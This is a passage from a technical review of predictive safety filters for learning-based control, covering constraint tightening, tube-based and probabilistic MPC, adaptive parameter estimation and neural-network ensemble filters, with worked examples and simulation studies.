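Suppose the filter in the example has horizon 3 and has just applied 0.3 at x = 0.5. Its stored plan has states 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and inputs 0.3, −0.4 and −0.4. A disturbance of 0.1 takes the real state to 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the filter finds no new plan, perhaps because the computer ran out of time. It then applies −0.4 − (0.9 − 0.8) = −0.5, which is the input limit. Without constraint tightening, the plan might have used the whole input range, leaving no room for this correction. The next state lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and one more step of the plan brings the system to within 0.1 of zero. The controller u = −x then keeps it there forever.

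The safety proof is an induction like SafeMPC's, with the fixed tube in place of the ellipsoids. The error starts in Ω and the feedback keeps it there, so the real state satisfies the real constraints wherever the plan satisfies the tightened ones. This holds until the system reaches the terminal safe set, where the terminal controller can take over. The learning input appears only in the objective, not in the constraints, so the proof holds however bad that input is.

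### Safety without recursive feasibility

This proof does not show that the planning problem remains solvable. Suppose an engineer knows that a car can always stop in time if it is travelling at 30 km/h or less and is at least 20 metres from an obstacle. These states form a safe set, but the car can leave the set while braking by coming closer than 20 metres. If the current plan ends 20 metres from the obstacle, the filter may find no plan that ends in the set one step later. The filter then keeps the car safe by following the old plan, but the learner cannot control the car while it does so.

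Recursive feasibility requires an invariant terminal set, meaning that from every nominal state in the set, some input within the tightened limits keeps the next nominal state there. As in Prajapat and colleagues' sampling method, the rest of the old plan and one more step inside the terminal set then form a new plan. This plan can start at z₁ because the measured state is in the tube around z₁. In the example, the plan through 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 becomes 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. The problem always has a solution, so the three cases reduce to the first.

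An invariant set takes more work to design. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that numerical approximations of such sets are generally not invariant. A common remedy is to let the plan miss the terminal set but penalize this heavily, which guarantees neither safety nor recursive feasibility.

### A safe set defined by planning

The filter's safe set consists of all states from which it can find a plan, together with the terminal safe set. This set doesn't have to be computed in advance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with two other kinds of filter. Reachability methods find the largest safe set but are practical only for systems with few state variables. A *control barrier function* b describes a safe set as the states where b(x) ≥ 0, and a filter based on it only has to check how much b falls in one step.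 But such functions are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and usually describe only part of the largest safe set. A predictive filter can start with a small terminal set around a resting state and enlarge the safe set by planning, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step. For linear dynamics and sets with flat sides, this problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

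A filter can have the largest possible safe set and still intervene needlessly. In the scalar example, the filter finds a plan from |x| ≤ 0.5 with horizon 1, from |x| ≤ 0.9 with horizon 2 and from every permitted state with horizon 3. Yet the horizon-3 filter rejects the safe input 0.4 at x = 0.5. A new three-step plan would exist from the next state, but the current plan would have only two steps left there, which is too few.

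### Enlarging the terminal set with old plans

A longer horizon makes the filter less conservative but takes more computation. Wabersich and Zeilinger found that the filter can instead become less conservative by reusing plans it has already computed. If the planning problem is convex, any weighted average of two successful plans is also a valid plan. Every nominal state between those on earlier plans therefore has a known route to the terminal set, so the filter can add these states to the set. The enlarged set is still invariant, which preserves recursive feasibility.

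In the scalar example with horizon 2, the first plan goes from x = 0.5 through z₁ = 0.4 to 0. Adding its states to the terminal set lets later plans end anywhere between 0 and 0.4. If the system returns to 0.5 and the learner proposes 0.5 again, z₁ can be as large as 0.8, and the filter applies 0.3 instead of −0.1. Adding the second plan's states extends the terminal set to 0.8. The third time, the filter applies 0.4, the best possible correction, while still planning two steps ahead.

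Enlarging the terminal set cannot make up for a poor model. All the added states satisfy the tightened constraints, so the wide tube that a poor model requires limits the terminal set no matter how many plans the filter has stored.

### The mass-spring-damper study

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. The position had to stay between −1 and 1, the velocity between −0.4 and 1 and the input between −2.5 and 2.5. The filter's model had 20% errors in the mass, spring and damper parameters. To build the tube, they took 600 uniformly sampled measurements of the true system and recorded the model's prediction error each time. They then used optimisation to look for a small ellipsoid that was invariant under all 600 prediction errors.

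The resulting tube has a half-width of about 0.15 in position and 0.29 in velocity, so the nominal velocity must stay above −0.11 even though the real limit is −0.4. The corrections can require up to 1.4 of the 2.5 units of input, which leaves only 1.1 for the plan.

The proposed input was a sum of two sine waves, chosen to produce informative data, rather than the output of a learning algorithm. Without the filter, it broke the state constraints within the first few steps. With a horizon of 20, the filter kept the system within its limits and changed the input only near the edge of the safe set. In a second run with a horizon of 10, the filter used earlier plans to enlarge its terminal set. After 115 steps, the set covered a significant part of the state space.

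Wabersich and Zeilinger base the tube's guarantee on a theorem that limits how often new samples would break the invariance condition. For 600 samples, it gives more than 99.99% confidence that at most 3% of further samples, drawn in the same way, would break the condition. This does not rule out violations, so it is weaker than their statement that the ellipsoid is valid for all possible errors with probability 0.97. The limit also assumes random samples, whereas a learner could repeatedly take the system to the states where the model error is largest. Here, those are the states where the mass is at one end of its range and moving at full speed towards the middle.

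*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) describes another drawback of treating model error as a disturbance. The size of the error usually depends on the state, so W must cover the largest error anywhere within the constraints. Relaxing the constraints therefore enlarges W and widens the tube, even if the system never uses the extra room.

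### How could anyone gather the 600 measurements safely?

Sampling states and inputs at random does no harm in a simulation, but on a real machine it would risk breaking the limits the filter is meant to enforce. If the 600 samples covered all permitted states and inputs evenly, about 9% of them would have taken the system over a limit in the next step.

Collecting data only near the resting position would be safer, because this system returns to rest by itself when the input is zero, but it would make the tube far too narrow. The model error is proportional to the state, so data from the inner tenth of the permitted range would show errors only a tenth as large as the worst ones. But if the engineer knows that the true system is linear, data from near rest also describe distant states, because the same matrices A and B apply everywhere.

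Dean and colleagues use this structure. They start with rough estimates of A and B and known limits on their errors, and design a controller that satisfies the constraints for every system within those limits. To make the data informative, they add a small random signal η to the controller's input:

u = Kx + η.

The design treats η as an additional disturbance of known maximum size, so the constraints hold during data collection too. The estimation error falls roughly in proportion to

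(s_w/s_η)·√((n + m)/T),

where s_w and s_η are the sizes of the disturbance and the added signal, n and m the numbers of state variables and inputs, and T the length of the run. Halving the error takes either a run four times as long or a signal twice as strong. But a stronger signal needs more room within the constraints. In simulations of a system with two state variables, tighter state limits reduced the strongest signal that the design could allow, and better initial estimates increased it.

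*Near-Optimal Design of Safe Output Feedback Controllers from Noisy Data* (2021) similarly uses rough initial estimates and a bounded exploration signal when the controller cannot measure the system's full state.

A single known safe action can be enough to start exploring safely. In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) studied the cooling of Google's data centres, where running the fans and water pumps very high is expensive but keeps the air cool enough. Their method assumes that applying this action constantly will bring the system to a safe state from any ordinary starting point. It finds a region around the safe action such that any sequence of actions from the region satisfies the constraints under every model that fits the data. The learner explores freely inside this region, which grows as the model improves.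 The guarantee covers one run of fixed length, and the risk adds up over repeated runs.

*Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) does not require informative initial data, a known terminal safe set or a known stabilising controller. Its method starts with a deliberately large set of possible models and acts cautiously until data have reduced the set. It chooses each input by weighing control performance against information. Each time it updates the model, it lowers the permitted probability of a violation so that the total over the whole run stays small. However, it assumes that the system is stable without any control and that the initial set contains the true model.

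The mass-spring-damper system could also have started with a very large W that shrinks as measurements arrive. But W cannot be arbitrarily large, because the filter can only operate once the model is good enough to leave some input for the plan. In the scalar example, if disturbances could reach 0.5, the corrections would need the whole input range, and the planned input would always have to be zero.

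### Probabilistic tubes for unbounded noise

Gaussian noise has no maximum, so no bounded set W contains it. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, replaced Ω with a set that contains the error at each step with a chosen probability. With K = −1 in the scalar example, the error equals the latest disturbance. If that disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error lies within ±0.116 with probability 98%, and the tightened state limit is 0.884 instead of 0.9.

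The robust filter can start a plan from any nominal state z₀ whose tube contains the measured state, because an error that starts anywhere in Ω stays in Ω. The probabilistic tube, however, is valid only if the error starts at zero and the planner never resets it. If the planner moved z₀ after each measurement, the error would follow a different distribution. Wabersich and colleagues therefore start each plan from the nominal state that the previous plan predicted. The measured state affects the choice of plan only through the objective.

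As a result, the constraints of the planning problem contain no noise. With an invariant terminal set, the problem remains solvable after a gust of any size. The gust may still push the real system over a limit, because the guarantee is only per-step. Input limits are also guaranteed only with a chosen probability, so after a rare large disturbance the correction may exceed what the motor can deliver. The analysis assumes that the motor delivers it anyway.

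Model error needs separate treatment because it depends on the state and is not random from step to step. Wabersich and colleagues bound it with a robust set that is valid with some probability, and add this set to the noise set. If each part holds with a probability of 99%, the combined tube holds with a probability of about 98%.

In one test, a simulated car had to stay within 1 metre of the centre of a road. The filter used a model obtained from 30 seconds of driving data and planned three seconds ahead with a 98% tube, which reduced the permitted distance from the centre to 0.87 metres. A learning algorithm adjusted the car's controller between episodes. Without the filter, the car left the road in many of the first 30 episodes, but with it the car stayed on the road in all 30.

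### Estimating parameters during operation

The original filter uses the same model and tube throughout. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) lets A and B depend on unknown parameters θ, such as the stiffness of a spring. The engineer supplies an initial set that contains the true values. After each step, the filter discards every θ for which the new measurement would require a disturbance larger than the assumed bound.

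Suppose the scalar system is x(k+1) = x(k) + θu(k) + w(k), with θ between 0.8 and 1.2 and |w| ≤ 0.1. If an input of 0.5 moves the state from 0 to 0.65, then 0.5θ must lie between 0.55 and 0.75, which rules out every θ below 1.1. If an input of 0.1 moves the state from 0 to 0.15, the measurement alone allows any θ from 0.5 to 2.5, so it does not narrow the original range. How fast the filter improves therefore depends on how strongly the learner's inputs excite the system.

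The set of possible parameters always contains the true value and can only shrink. Every plan that was valid before an update is still valid after it, so the safe set never shrinks. The three-case algorithm needs no changes. The measurements could make the parameter set increasingly complicated, so Didier and colleagues suggest enclosing it in a simple box after each update.

The tube's cross-sections all have the same shape, but the planner also adapts the size of each one to the plan. This reduces conservatism even before any learning, because an error in a spring's stiffness has little effect while the spring is nearly relaxed. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) combines this type of tube with least-squares estimation, whose error bounds hold after finitely many measurements.

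Didier and colleagues simulated chains of three and eight masses joined by springs of unknown stiffness. Each mass has a position and a velocity, so the longer chain has 16 state variables. The table gives the estimated share of permitted states from which each filter could find a plan, based on 100,000 random states.

| Filter | 3 masses | 8 masses |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with parameter error counted as disturbance | 38% | Tube too complex to compute |
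| Adaptive, before learning | 62% | 24% |
| Adaptive, after 150 steps | 75% | 48% |
| Adaptive, with enlarged terminal set | 79% | 53% |

Learning helped the longer chain more because it had more unknown parameters and started with a smaller safe set. Most of the gain came from the parameter estimates and only a little from the enlarged terminal set. Solving the planning problem took an average of 6 milliseconds for three masses and 340 milliseconds for eight. The controller was meant to act every 200 milliseconds, so this implementation was too slow for real-time use on the longer chain.

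### Optimising the tube along with the plan

The filters above use a correction gain K that the designer fixes in advance. A strong gain keeps the tube narrow but uses more of the input range, and the best compromise depends on which limit is close. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) lets the planner choose the corrections together with the nominal plan. The correction at each step can depend on all the errors up to that point, with different gains for each error.

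Optimising the gains directly is a hard problem, because the error after several steps contains products of them. *System level synthesis* avoids these products by optimising the effects of the disturbances instead. One matrix, Φ_x, describes how each past disturbance affects each later state, and another, Φ_u, describes how it affects each later input. The system's dynamics impose linear equations on these matrices, and every pair that satisfies the equations corresponds to a feedback controller. If disturbances can range from −1 to 1 in each component, a state limit a·x ≤ b becomes

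a·z_k + ‖a·Φ_x,k‖₁ ≤ b,

where Φ_x,k is the part of Φ_x that describes the state at step k. The second term adds up the absolute effects of all the disturbances, which gives the exact margin that the worst combination requires. The whole problem remains a quadratic program. With an invariant terminal set, it is also recursively feasible.

Leeman and colleagues tested this filter on a *double integrator*, a simple model of an object whose acceleration the controller sets, such as a spacecraft turning about one axis. They could compute the largest possible safe set because the system has only two state variables. With a horizon of 10, the new filter's safe set was nearly as large as this one and much larger than the original filter's. The new filter also made smaller changes to unsafe inputs. But it took about 66 milliseconds to solve each problem, compared with 5 for the original, using code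 that they had not optimised for speed.

They also designed a version that needs no optimisation during operation. A single advance calculation finds the largest box of states from which a fixed sequence of feedback rules returns the system to the box within N steps, whatever the disturbances. The system may leave the box during those steps, as long as it satisfies the constraints. The filter applies the learning controller's input if the next state is certain to be in the box, and otherwise follows the precomputed rules. This check took about 0.03 milliseconds, but the box's simple shape makes the filter more conservative than the version that plans at every step.

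## How does the filter handle nonlinear systems and uncertain models?

The linear filter can use one fixed tube for every plan because its error dynamics do not depend on the planned input. In a nonlinear system they do, so the same model error may shrink near one planned state and grow near another. Wabersich and Zeilinger extended the filter to nonlinear systems in their 2018 preprint, *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. The journal version, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), revises the theory and experiments.

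This filter plans a single trajectory using the best available estimate of the dynamics. It makes the constraints stricter for later steps of the plan, whereas SafeMPC computes how far errors could push the system from the planned trajectory. The dynamics are x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k); θ), where θ stands for unknown parameters whose probability distribution comes from data. As in SafeMPC, the system itself is deterministic and the guarantee is joint, meaning that with probability at least p, the constraints hold at every step.

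### Planning with a perfect model

Suppose first that the model is exact. As with the linear filter, each N-step plan must end in a terminal safe set that need not be invariant, so a plan may exist at one step but not at the next.

If the filter can't find an N-step plan, it solves the problem again with horizon N − 1. A solution must exist, because the rest of the previous plan is one. If there is still no N-step plan one step later, the filter tries N − 2, and so on until the system reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. The filter returns to the full horizon as soon as it finds an N-step plan.

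The linear filter follows its stored plan in this situation, so the learner has no influence until the filter finds a new plan. The nonlinear filter still computes the input closest to the learning input each time it solves a shorter problem, so the learner keeps some influence, though less as the horizon shrinks.

### Leaving room to catch up

When the model is wrong, the real next state differs from the planned one, and the rest of the old plan starts in the wrong place. A new plan has to start from the real state and catch up with the old plan, which takes extra room. The filter reserves this room in advance. It writes every limit in the form aᵀx ≤ 1 and, at step i of the plan, replaces the 1 with 1 − εᵢ, where

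ε₀ = 0 and εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε·(√ρ)ⁱ.

Adding up the terms gives the margin after i steps, εᵢ = ε·(1 − (√ρ)ⁱ)/(1 − √ρ). The designer chooses ε, the margin after one step. Each step multiplies the distance to the old plan by at most √ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1, so a smaller ρ means the system can catch up faster.

For example, with the limit x ≤ 1, ε = 0.1 and √ρ = 0.5, the tightened limits for steps 0 to 3 are 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. Suppose a plan reaches each of these limits, and a model error of 0.1 takes the real state at step 1 to 1 instead of 0.9. The new plan starts 0.1 away from the old one and halves the gap at each step. Its next states are 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.9 and 0.825 + 0.025 = 0.85, which are the limits for its steps 1 and 2. The new plan stays within the limits because each increase in the tightening equals the gap that remains at that step.

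In the preprint's pendulum experiment, ρ was 0.99 and ε was 0.02. The angle, measured from hanging straight down, had to stay between −60° and 185°, and the motor torque could not exceed 0.6 Nm. The formula gives these limits along a plan:

| Step i | εᵢ | Largest angle | Smallest angle | Largest torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 185° | −60° | 0.60 Nm |
| 1 | 0.020 | 181.3° | −58.8° | 0.59 Nm |
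| 2 | 0.040 | 177.6° | −57.6° | 0.58 Nm |
| 5 | 0.099 | 166.7° | −54.1° | 0.54 Nm |
| 10 | 0.196 | 148.8° | −48.3° | 0.48 Nm |
| 19 | 0.363 | 117.8° | −38.2° | 0.38 Nm |

A plan may pass through the upright position (180°) at its next step, but it must be heading back down one step later. The terminal set also shrinks from its original ±30°, so a 20-step plan must end within ±18.6°.

For the linear filter, a longer horizon takes more computation but makes the filter less conservative. Here, each additional step also tightens the limits. With these values of ρ and ε, the margin would exceed the whole limit at step 58, so no plan could be longer than 57 steps.

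### Which systems can catch up?

The proof assumes that some tracking policy π can steer the system from a state x towards a nearby planned state z. A function V(x, z) measures the gap between them and lies between c_l‖x − z‖² and c_u‖x − z‖². If V starts below some threshold δ, it falls to at most ρ·V in one step under π. The factor ρ is close to 0 if the controller can reach any nearby planned state in one step, and close to 1 if the system responds slowly. The policy's correction to the planned input is at most π_max times the gap.

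An engineer can check this property by linearising the dynamics at every permitted state and input. Feedback must be able to stabilise each linear approximation, and the approximations must not change too quickly along a trajectory. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that this test may be too strict for systems whose approximations change quickly.

The filter never uses π or V, because the proof only needs them to exist. The engineer therefore does not have to design a tracking controller for a nonlinear system, but this makes it harder to handle a failure of the optimisation software. SafeMPC and the linear filter can follow a stored plan when this happens. Here, the theorem shows that a shorter plan exists, but software for nonlinear problems may not find it, and replaying the stored inputs without feedback would leave the error uncorrected. An engineer who does know a suitable π could use it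 to follow the stored plan.

### Keeping plans where the model is accurate

The margins are large enough only if the model error is small. A single bound for all states, like the linear filter's W, would usually be far too large. The filter therefore uses an error set E(x, u) for each state and input. This set is small where data support the model well and large elsewhere. The filter accepts a plan only if the error set at every planned state and input fits inside a fixed *admissible error set*.

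This constraint steers plans around poorly known regions without requiring a map of them in advance. As new data shrink the error sets, more plans automatically become acceptable. The admissible set also shrinks by the factor 1 − εᵢ along the plan, because a plan that is catching up passes through slightly different states, where model uncertainty may be higher.

A fixed limit on the error rules out a plan through an uncertain region even if the constraints are far away. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) describes a more flexible method, in which the planner treats the tube size as an additional variable that grows with the uncertainty along the plan. A plan can then cross an uncertain region if it stays far enough from the constraints. The method also guarantees recursive feasibility.

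In both versions of the safety filter, the error sets must contain the true error at all steps jointly, with probability at least p. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that the usual Gaussian process bounds do not ensure this because they hold only point by point.

### What the theorem leaves open

The preprint's theorem states that for every ε > 0 there is some ê > 0 such that the filter is safe with probability at least p if

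- every error in the admissible set is no larger than ê, and
- the filter can find a plan at the start.

The proof is by induction. If the real next state is within ê of the planned one, the tracking policy produces a plan that is one step shorter and satisfies the constraints. Repeating this step shows that the system reaches the terminal set. As with the linear filter, the argument holds for any learning input.

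The theorem does not give a usable value for ê. The proof contains formulas for it, such as

ê ≤ √(c_l/c_u)·ε/‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ measures how steeply the scaled state constraints change. But c_l and c_u belong to the function V, which the engineer need not know. The theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently accurate model is enough, without telling the engineer whether a particular model qualifies. A very small ê doesn't solve the problem either, because the filter may then find no plan at the start.

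The journal version adds a condition that was missing from the preprint's proof. Let L be the fastest rate at which the error sets change with distance. A plan that is catching up may meet extra uncertainty of up to L times its distance from the old plan, and the allowance for this uncertainty is a fraction ε of the admissible error. Because the distance is also proportional to the admissible error, lowering that error shrinks the bound on the extra uncertainty and the allowance by the same factor, so it doesn't help the uncertainty fit within the allowance. The preprint's proof omits a factor that would have shown this.

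The revised theorem requires L ≤ c·ε for a constant c that depends on the system. If c_l = c_u, π_max = 1 and the admissible errors form a ball, then c = 1/2. With ε = 0.02, the model's uncertainty could then rise by at most 0.01 per unit of distance. A model whose uncertainty rises sharply at the edge of its data would not meet this condition.

### Swinging up a pendulum

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the preprint's filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to upright without overshooting by more than 5°. The pendulum had a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 metres, so gravity exerted a torque of up to 0.74 Nm, more than the motor's limit of 0.6 Nm. The motor therefore could not lift the pendulum directly and had to swing it back first to gain speed.

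The learner applied full torque in one direction, then in the other, and used random search to find the best time to switch. Each episode lasted 70 steps of 0.05 seconds. The filter planned 20 steps, or one second, ahead. Its model was a polynomial in the angle, speed and torque, fitted to a small amount of data from near the hanging position and updated after each episode.

The terminal safe set contained all states within 30° of hanging down and with speeds of at most 30° per second, and its controller switched the motor off. This set is not invariant, because a pendulum at 30° that is still moving outward at 30° per second can swing to almost 31° before it turns back. But the pendulum stays far inside the real limits, which is all the filter requires.

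The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of operation, without violating a constraint. The same learner violated the constraints when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the tightening by simulation instead of calculating it from the theorem. They draw possible parameters and starting states at random, simulate the filter on each, and reduce the admissible error until every simulation satisfies the constraints. The run therefore illustrates the method but does not check the theorem's bound.

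A rough calculation suggests that the run does not meet the proof's bound on model error. With the terminal set's angle limit written as |angle|/30° ≤ 1, the left side changes by 1.91 per radian, so the proof allows an error of at most 0.02/1.91 ≈ 0.0105, while the run allowed 0.02. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger error may still be safe. The error sets were also narrow, because the filter measured uncertainty by one standard deviation, which covers only 68% of cases for a normal distribution.

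### Entering unknown regions gradually

Suppose the model of a pendulum is almost exact up to 60°, where its data end, and its uncertainty rises by 0.0001 per degree beyond that. If the admissible error is 0.002, the learner can go no further than 80°. The admissible error is smaller late in the plan. With the tightening from the table, it is about 0.0013 at step 19, so the plan must have brought the pendulum back to 73° or less by then. Once the learner has collected data up to 80°, it can reach 100° by the same calculation, provided that the pendulum can still return in time.

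The learner thus advances from the edge of its data, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, but without certifying a region on a grid. The filter is not designed to collect informative measurements, so the permitted region may stop growing if the learner never proposes an input that leads towards the edge.

New data reduce interventions because they make the nominal plan more accurate and relax the limit on uncertainty. They do not change ρ or ε, so the filter keeps its full safety margins even with an excellent model, unless the engineer chooses new values. The theorem covers only one fixed model. When the learner updates the model after every episode, each new model has its own chance of being wrong, and in the worst case these chances add up across episodes.

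In the journal version, a second pendulum experiment shows the effect of data more clearly. The angle limits were −90° and 190°, and the learner chose two switching times over 120 episodes. A filter based on ten measurements near the hanging position allowed only cautious movements. Wabersich and Zeilinger then gave the filter the 18,000 measurements from that run. The filter became much less conservative, and the pendulum completed the swing-up.

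Part of the caution came from the settings. The filter planned 50 steps ahead with ρ = 0.999 and ε = 0.02. With these values, the tightening formula gives ε₅₀ ≈ 0.99, so every full-length plan would have to end within about 0.4° of hanging straight down.

The journal model also had an advantage because it included the sine in the pendulum's equation of motion, which the preprint's polynomial could only approximate, and had to learn only eight coefficients. Data from small angles are much more informative about large angles when the form of the equation is known. The error sets were wider than before, at about 2.4 standard deviations, but this width gives 95% coverage only at a single state and input. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, about 3.9 standard deviations would be enough to cover all states and inputs at once.

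The engineer can also allow faster exploration by lowering the required probability p, which shrinks the error sets. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that one might lower p during an initial exploration phase and raise it for long-term operation. A lower p increases the risk of violations, so it suits machines that can survive an occasional one.

### A larger system and a check by simulation

The journal version also tests the filter on a simulated quadrotor, using a model with ten state variables and three inputs. The drone had to descend from 3.5 metres to a point 20 centimetres above the ground without dropping below 17.5 centimetres or exceeding a vertical speed of 1 metre per second. The terminal safe set was any altitude above 1.5 metres, where a slow, hand-tuned controller could keep the drone safe. The data for the model came from 60-second experiments with random inputs at a safe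 altitude.

The drone satisfied the constraints in all 240 learning episodes with the filter, but hit the ground many times without it. A system of this size is far too large for Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid. But a real drone gains extra lift close to the ground, and data collected at a safe altitude would not show this effect. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a filter on hardware in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*. Their filter used a nonlinear vehicle model to keep a miniature remote-controlled car on its track.

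Because the theorem's constants are hard to compute, Wabersich and Zeilinger propose a statistical check for tasks of limited length. The engineer simulates the filter and learner with randomly drawn parameters and starting states, and counts the runs without a violation. If 99% of the runs are safe, 1,656 simulations are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the probability of safety is at least 95%. The number of simulations doesn't depend on the system's complexity, but it rises quickly as the gap between the observed success rate and the required probability of safety shrinks. The engineer would need about 106,000 simulations to establish 99% safety from a success rate of 99.5%.

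The check is weaker than the theorem in two ways. The simulated parameters come from the model's own probability distribution, so the check cannot detect errors in that distribution. The check also covers only the learning policy used in the simulations, while the theorem holds for any learner, so an engineer who relies on the check would have to repeat it whenever learning changes the policy.

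## Can a filter rely on a neural network model, or on no model?

Most filters described so far use either a physical model with a few unknown coefficients or a Gaussian process. Neither suits a machine with many state variables whose physics nobody can write down accurately. A Gaussian process requires computing with a matrix that has one row and one column for every measurement. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues started a drone experiment with 65,536 measurements in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), and the matrix for these would have over four billion entries. A neural network can learn from that much data and needs no prior model, but there is usually no proven limit on its prediction error.

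### What a network's uncertainty means

A *probabilistic* neural network predicts the next state as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance s². For a single state variable, training minimises the sum of

e²/s² + ln s²

over all recorded steps, where e is the prediction error. The best s² for a group of similar states is their average squared error, so the network learns how scattered its data are. The formula says nothing about states without data, where a network, unlike a Gaussian process, may be wrong and still predict a small variance.

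Researchers therefore train an *ensemble* of several networks with different random starting weights. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere. This disagreement estimates *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The variance s² estimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in the machine itself. As with SOOPER's ensemble, the predictions can still agree and be wrong.

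These ensembles have no proven error bound like the one for Gaussian processes, so a safety theorem has to assume that the model is calibrated.

### A tube for every network

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes X-MPSC, a filter built on an ensemble of neural networks. Before exploration begins, the method trains the networks and the agent's first policy on data from an initial safe controller.

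At each step, the filter looks for one sequence of planned inputs and computes a separate tube for each network. Every tube must satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal safe set. The filter chooses among valid plans and falls back on the previous plan in the same way as the linear filter.

Suppose a drone's roll angle must stay below 10° and three networks predict 7°, 8° and 11°. The filter rejects the plan because one network predicts a violation, even though the average prediction is below the limit. Gronauer and colleagues cannot bound the probability that at least one network is close to the truth, as Prajapat and colleagues can for their sampled models.

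The tubes are also approximate. Each grows by the network's predicted variance and by a linear approximation of how earlier errors spread. Unlike SafeMPC, X-MPSC does not add a margin for the error in that approximation.

The evidence for X-MPSC's safety is therefore empirical. In simulation, Gronauer and colleagues found that it violated constraints significantly less than other reinforcement learning algorithms that try to respect them. When they added a rough physical model of the system, the violations fell to zero.

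Frauenknecht and colleagues criticise X-MPSC for allowing *model exploitation*. An optimiser searching for a plan that satisfies all the constraints may find one that looks safe only because the model is wrong. If the training data never included a drone tilted by 30° and the networks happen to predict that it will level itself, the filter can accept a plan that goes through that state.

### Separating noise from ignorance

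The filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues propose, UPSi, forbids plans through states and inputs where the networks disagree too much. For one state variable, let network i predict a mean mᵢ and a variance sᵢ². UPSi combines the predictions into a noise variance S, a mean μ and a disagreement D:

S = 1 / average(1/sᵢ²),

μ = S · average(mᵢ/sᵢ²),

D = average((mᵢ − μ)²).

The certainty is G = S/(S + D), which is 1 when the networks agree perfectly and approaches 0 as their disagreement grows. Suppose two networks predict 1.00 and 1.02, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. Then S = 0.0009, D = 0.0001 and G = 0.9. If the second network predicted 1.06, G would be 0.5.

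A state and input belong to the *certain set* if G, averaged over all state variables, is at least a threshold ξ. The experiments used 0.9 for a pendulum and a drone and 0.7 for a cart with a pole. Because G is averaged, a plan with four state variables and a threshold of 0.7 could pass even if the networks agreed on three variables and disagreed completely on the fourth. The certainty also depends on the noise. With one variable and a threshold of 0.9, the disagreement can be as large as a third of the noise's standard deviation, so the test allows larger model errors on a noisier machine.

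### How UPSi computes reachable sets

UPSi encloses the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid, as SafeMPC does. The centre z moves to the combined prediction μ(z, u). The filter stretches the old ellipsoid according to the linearised dynamics, adds an ellipsoid for the noise and then adds a ball for the error of the linear approximation. For one state variable, the half-width r grows to

|F|·r + √ε·√S + ½ℓ·(1 + |K|)²·r² + ℓ_s·√ε·√(1 + K²)·r.

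Here F is the linearised effect of an error after feedback with gain K, and √ε is the largest possible noise, measured in standard deviations. The constant ℓ bounds the curvature of the dynamics, and ℓ_s bounds how quickly the noise level changes from state to state.

This formula has no term for the networks' error, whereas SafeMPC adds β·σ at every step. UPSi uses the disagreement D only to decide where a plan may go. Inside the certain set, its theory assumes that the combined prediction is exactly right on average and that the estimated noise is at least as large as the real noise. The real noise must also be bounded, and the engineer must know ε, ℓ and ℓ_s. Under these assumptions, the tube provably contains every possible trajectory.

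The assumption about the mean is the hardest to justify. If F = 1 and all the networks are wrong by 0.01 in the same direction at every step, the real trajectory drifts 0.1 from the prediction in ten steps. The tube contains it only if the noise estimate happens to be large enough. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that sufficiently large networks typically satisfy the assumption about the mean, and that an engineer can enforce the assumption about noise by starting training with a large variance. Neither argument gives a probability that the assumptions hold, so the theorem is conditional on calibration and has no counterpart to the 1 − δ in the Gaussian process results.

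### Keeping the whole tube certain

The whole tube must lie in the certain set, because the real state may be anywhere inside it. Suppose G changes by at most ℓ_G per unit of distance, and the real state and input can differ from the planned pair by at most R. Then a certainty of at least ξ + ℓ_G·R at the planned pair is enough. The paper instead requires a ball of radius ℓ_G·R around the planned pair to lie in the certain set. That ball is sure to cover the tube only if ℓ_G is at least 1, so the printed condition is too weak for smaller values.

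A further theorem shows that a plan exists at every later step, so the system stays safe for the whole run. The theorem assumes an initial controller with an invariant safe set that the first data cover well, and a terminal controller that also keeps the tube from growing too wide. It also requires the certain set never to shrink when the networks are retrained, but in practice retraining on new data can make a network worse elsewhere.

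The theorem also assumes that each new tube is no wider than the remainder of the old one, and the proof concludes from this that the new tube lies inside the old one. This does not follow, because the two tubes have different centres. For example, the interval 0.1 ± 0.15 is narrower than 0 ± 0.2 but extends past it, to 0.25. The gap would close if the theorem directly assumed that the new tube lies inside the old one.

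### Learning a policy with the same networks

UPSi works with model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an existing algorithm that trains a policy mostly on short trajectories simulated by a learned ensemble of networks. The filter uses the same ensemble, so it needs no separate model. In the real environment, the filter corrects the agent's inputs. The networks are then retrained on the resulting data, which should enlarge the certain set and give the agent more freedom.

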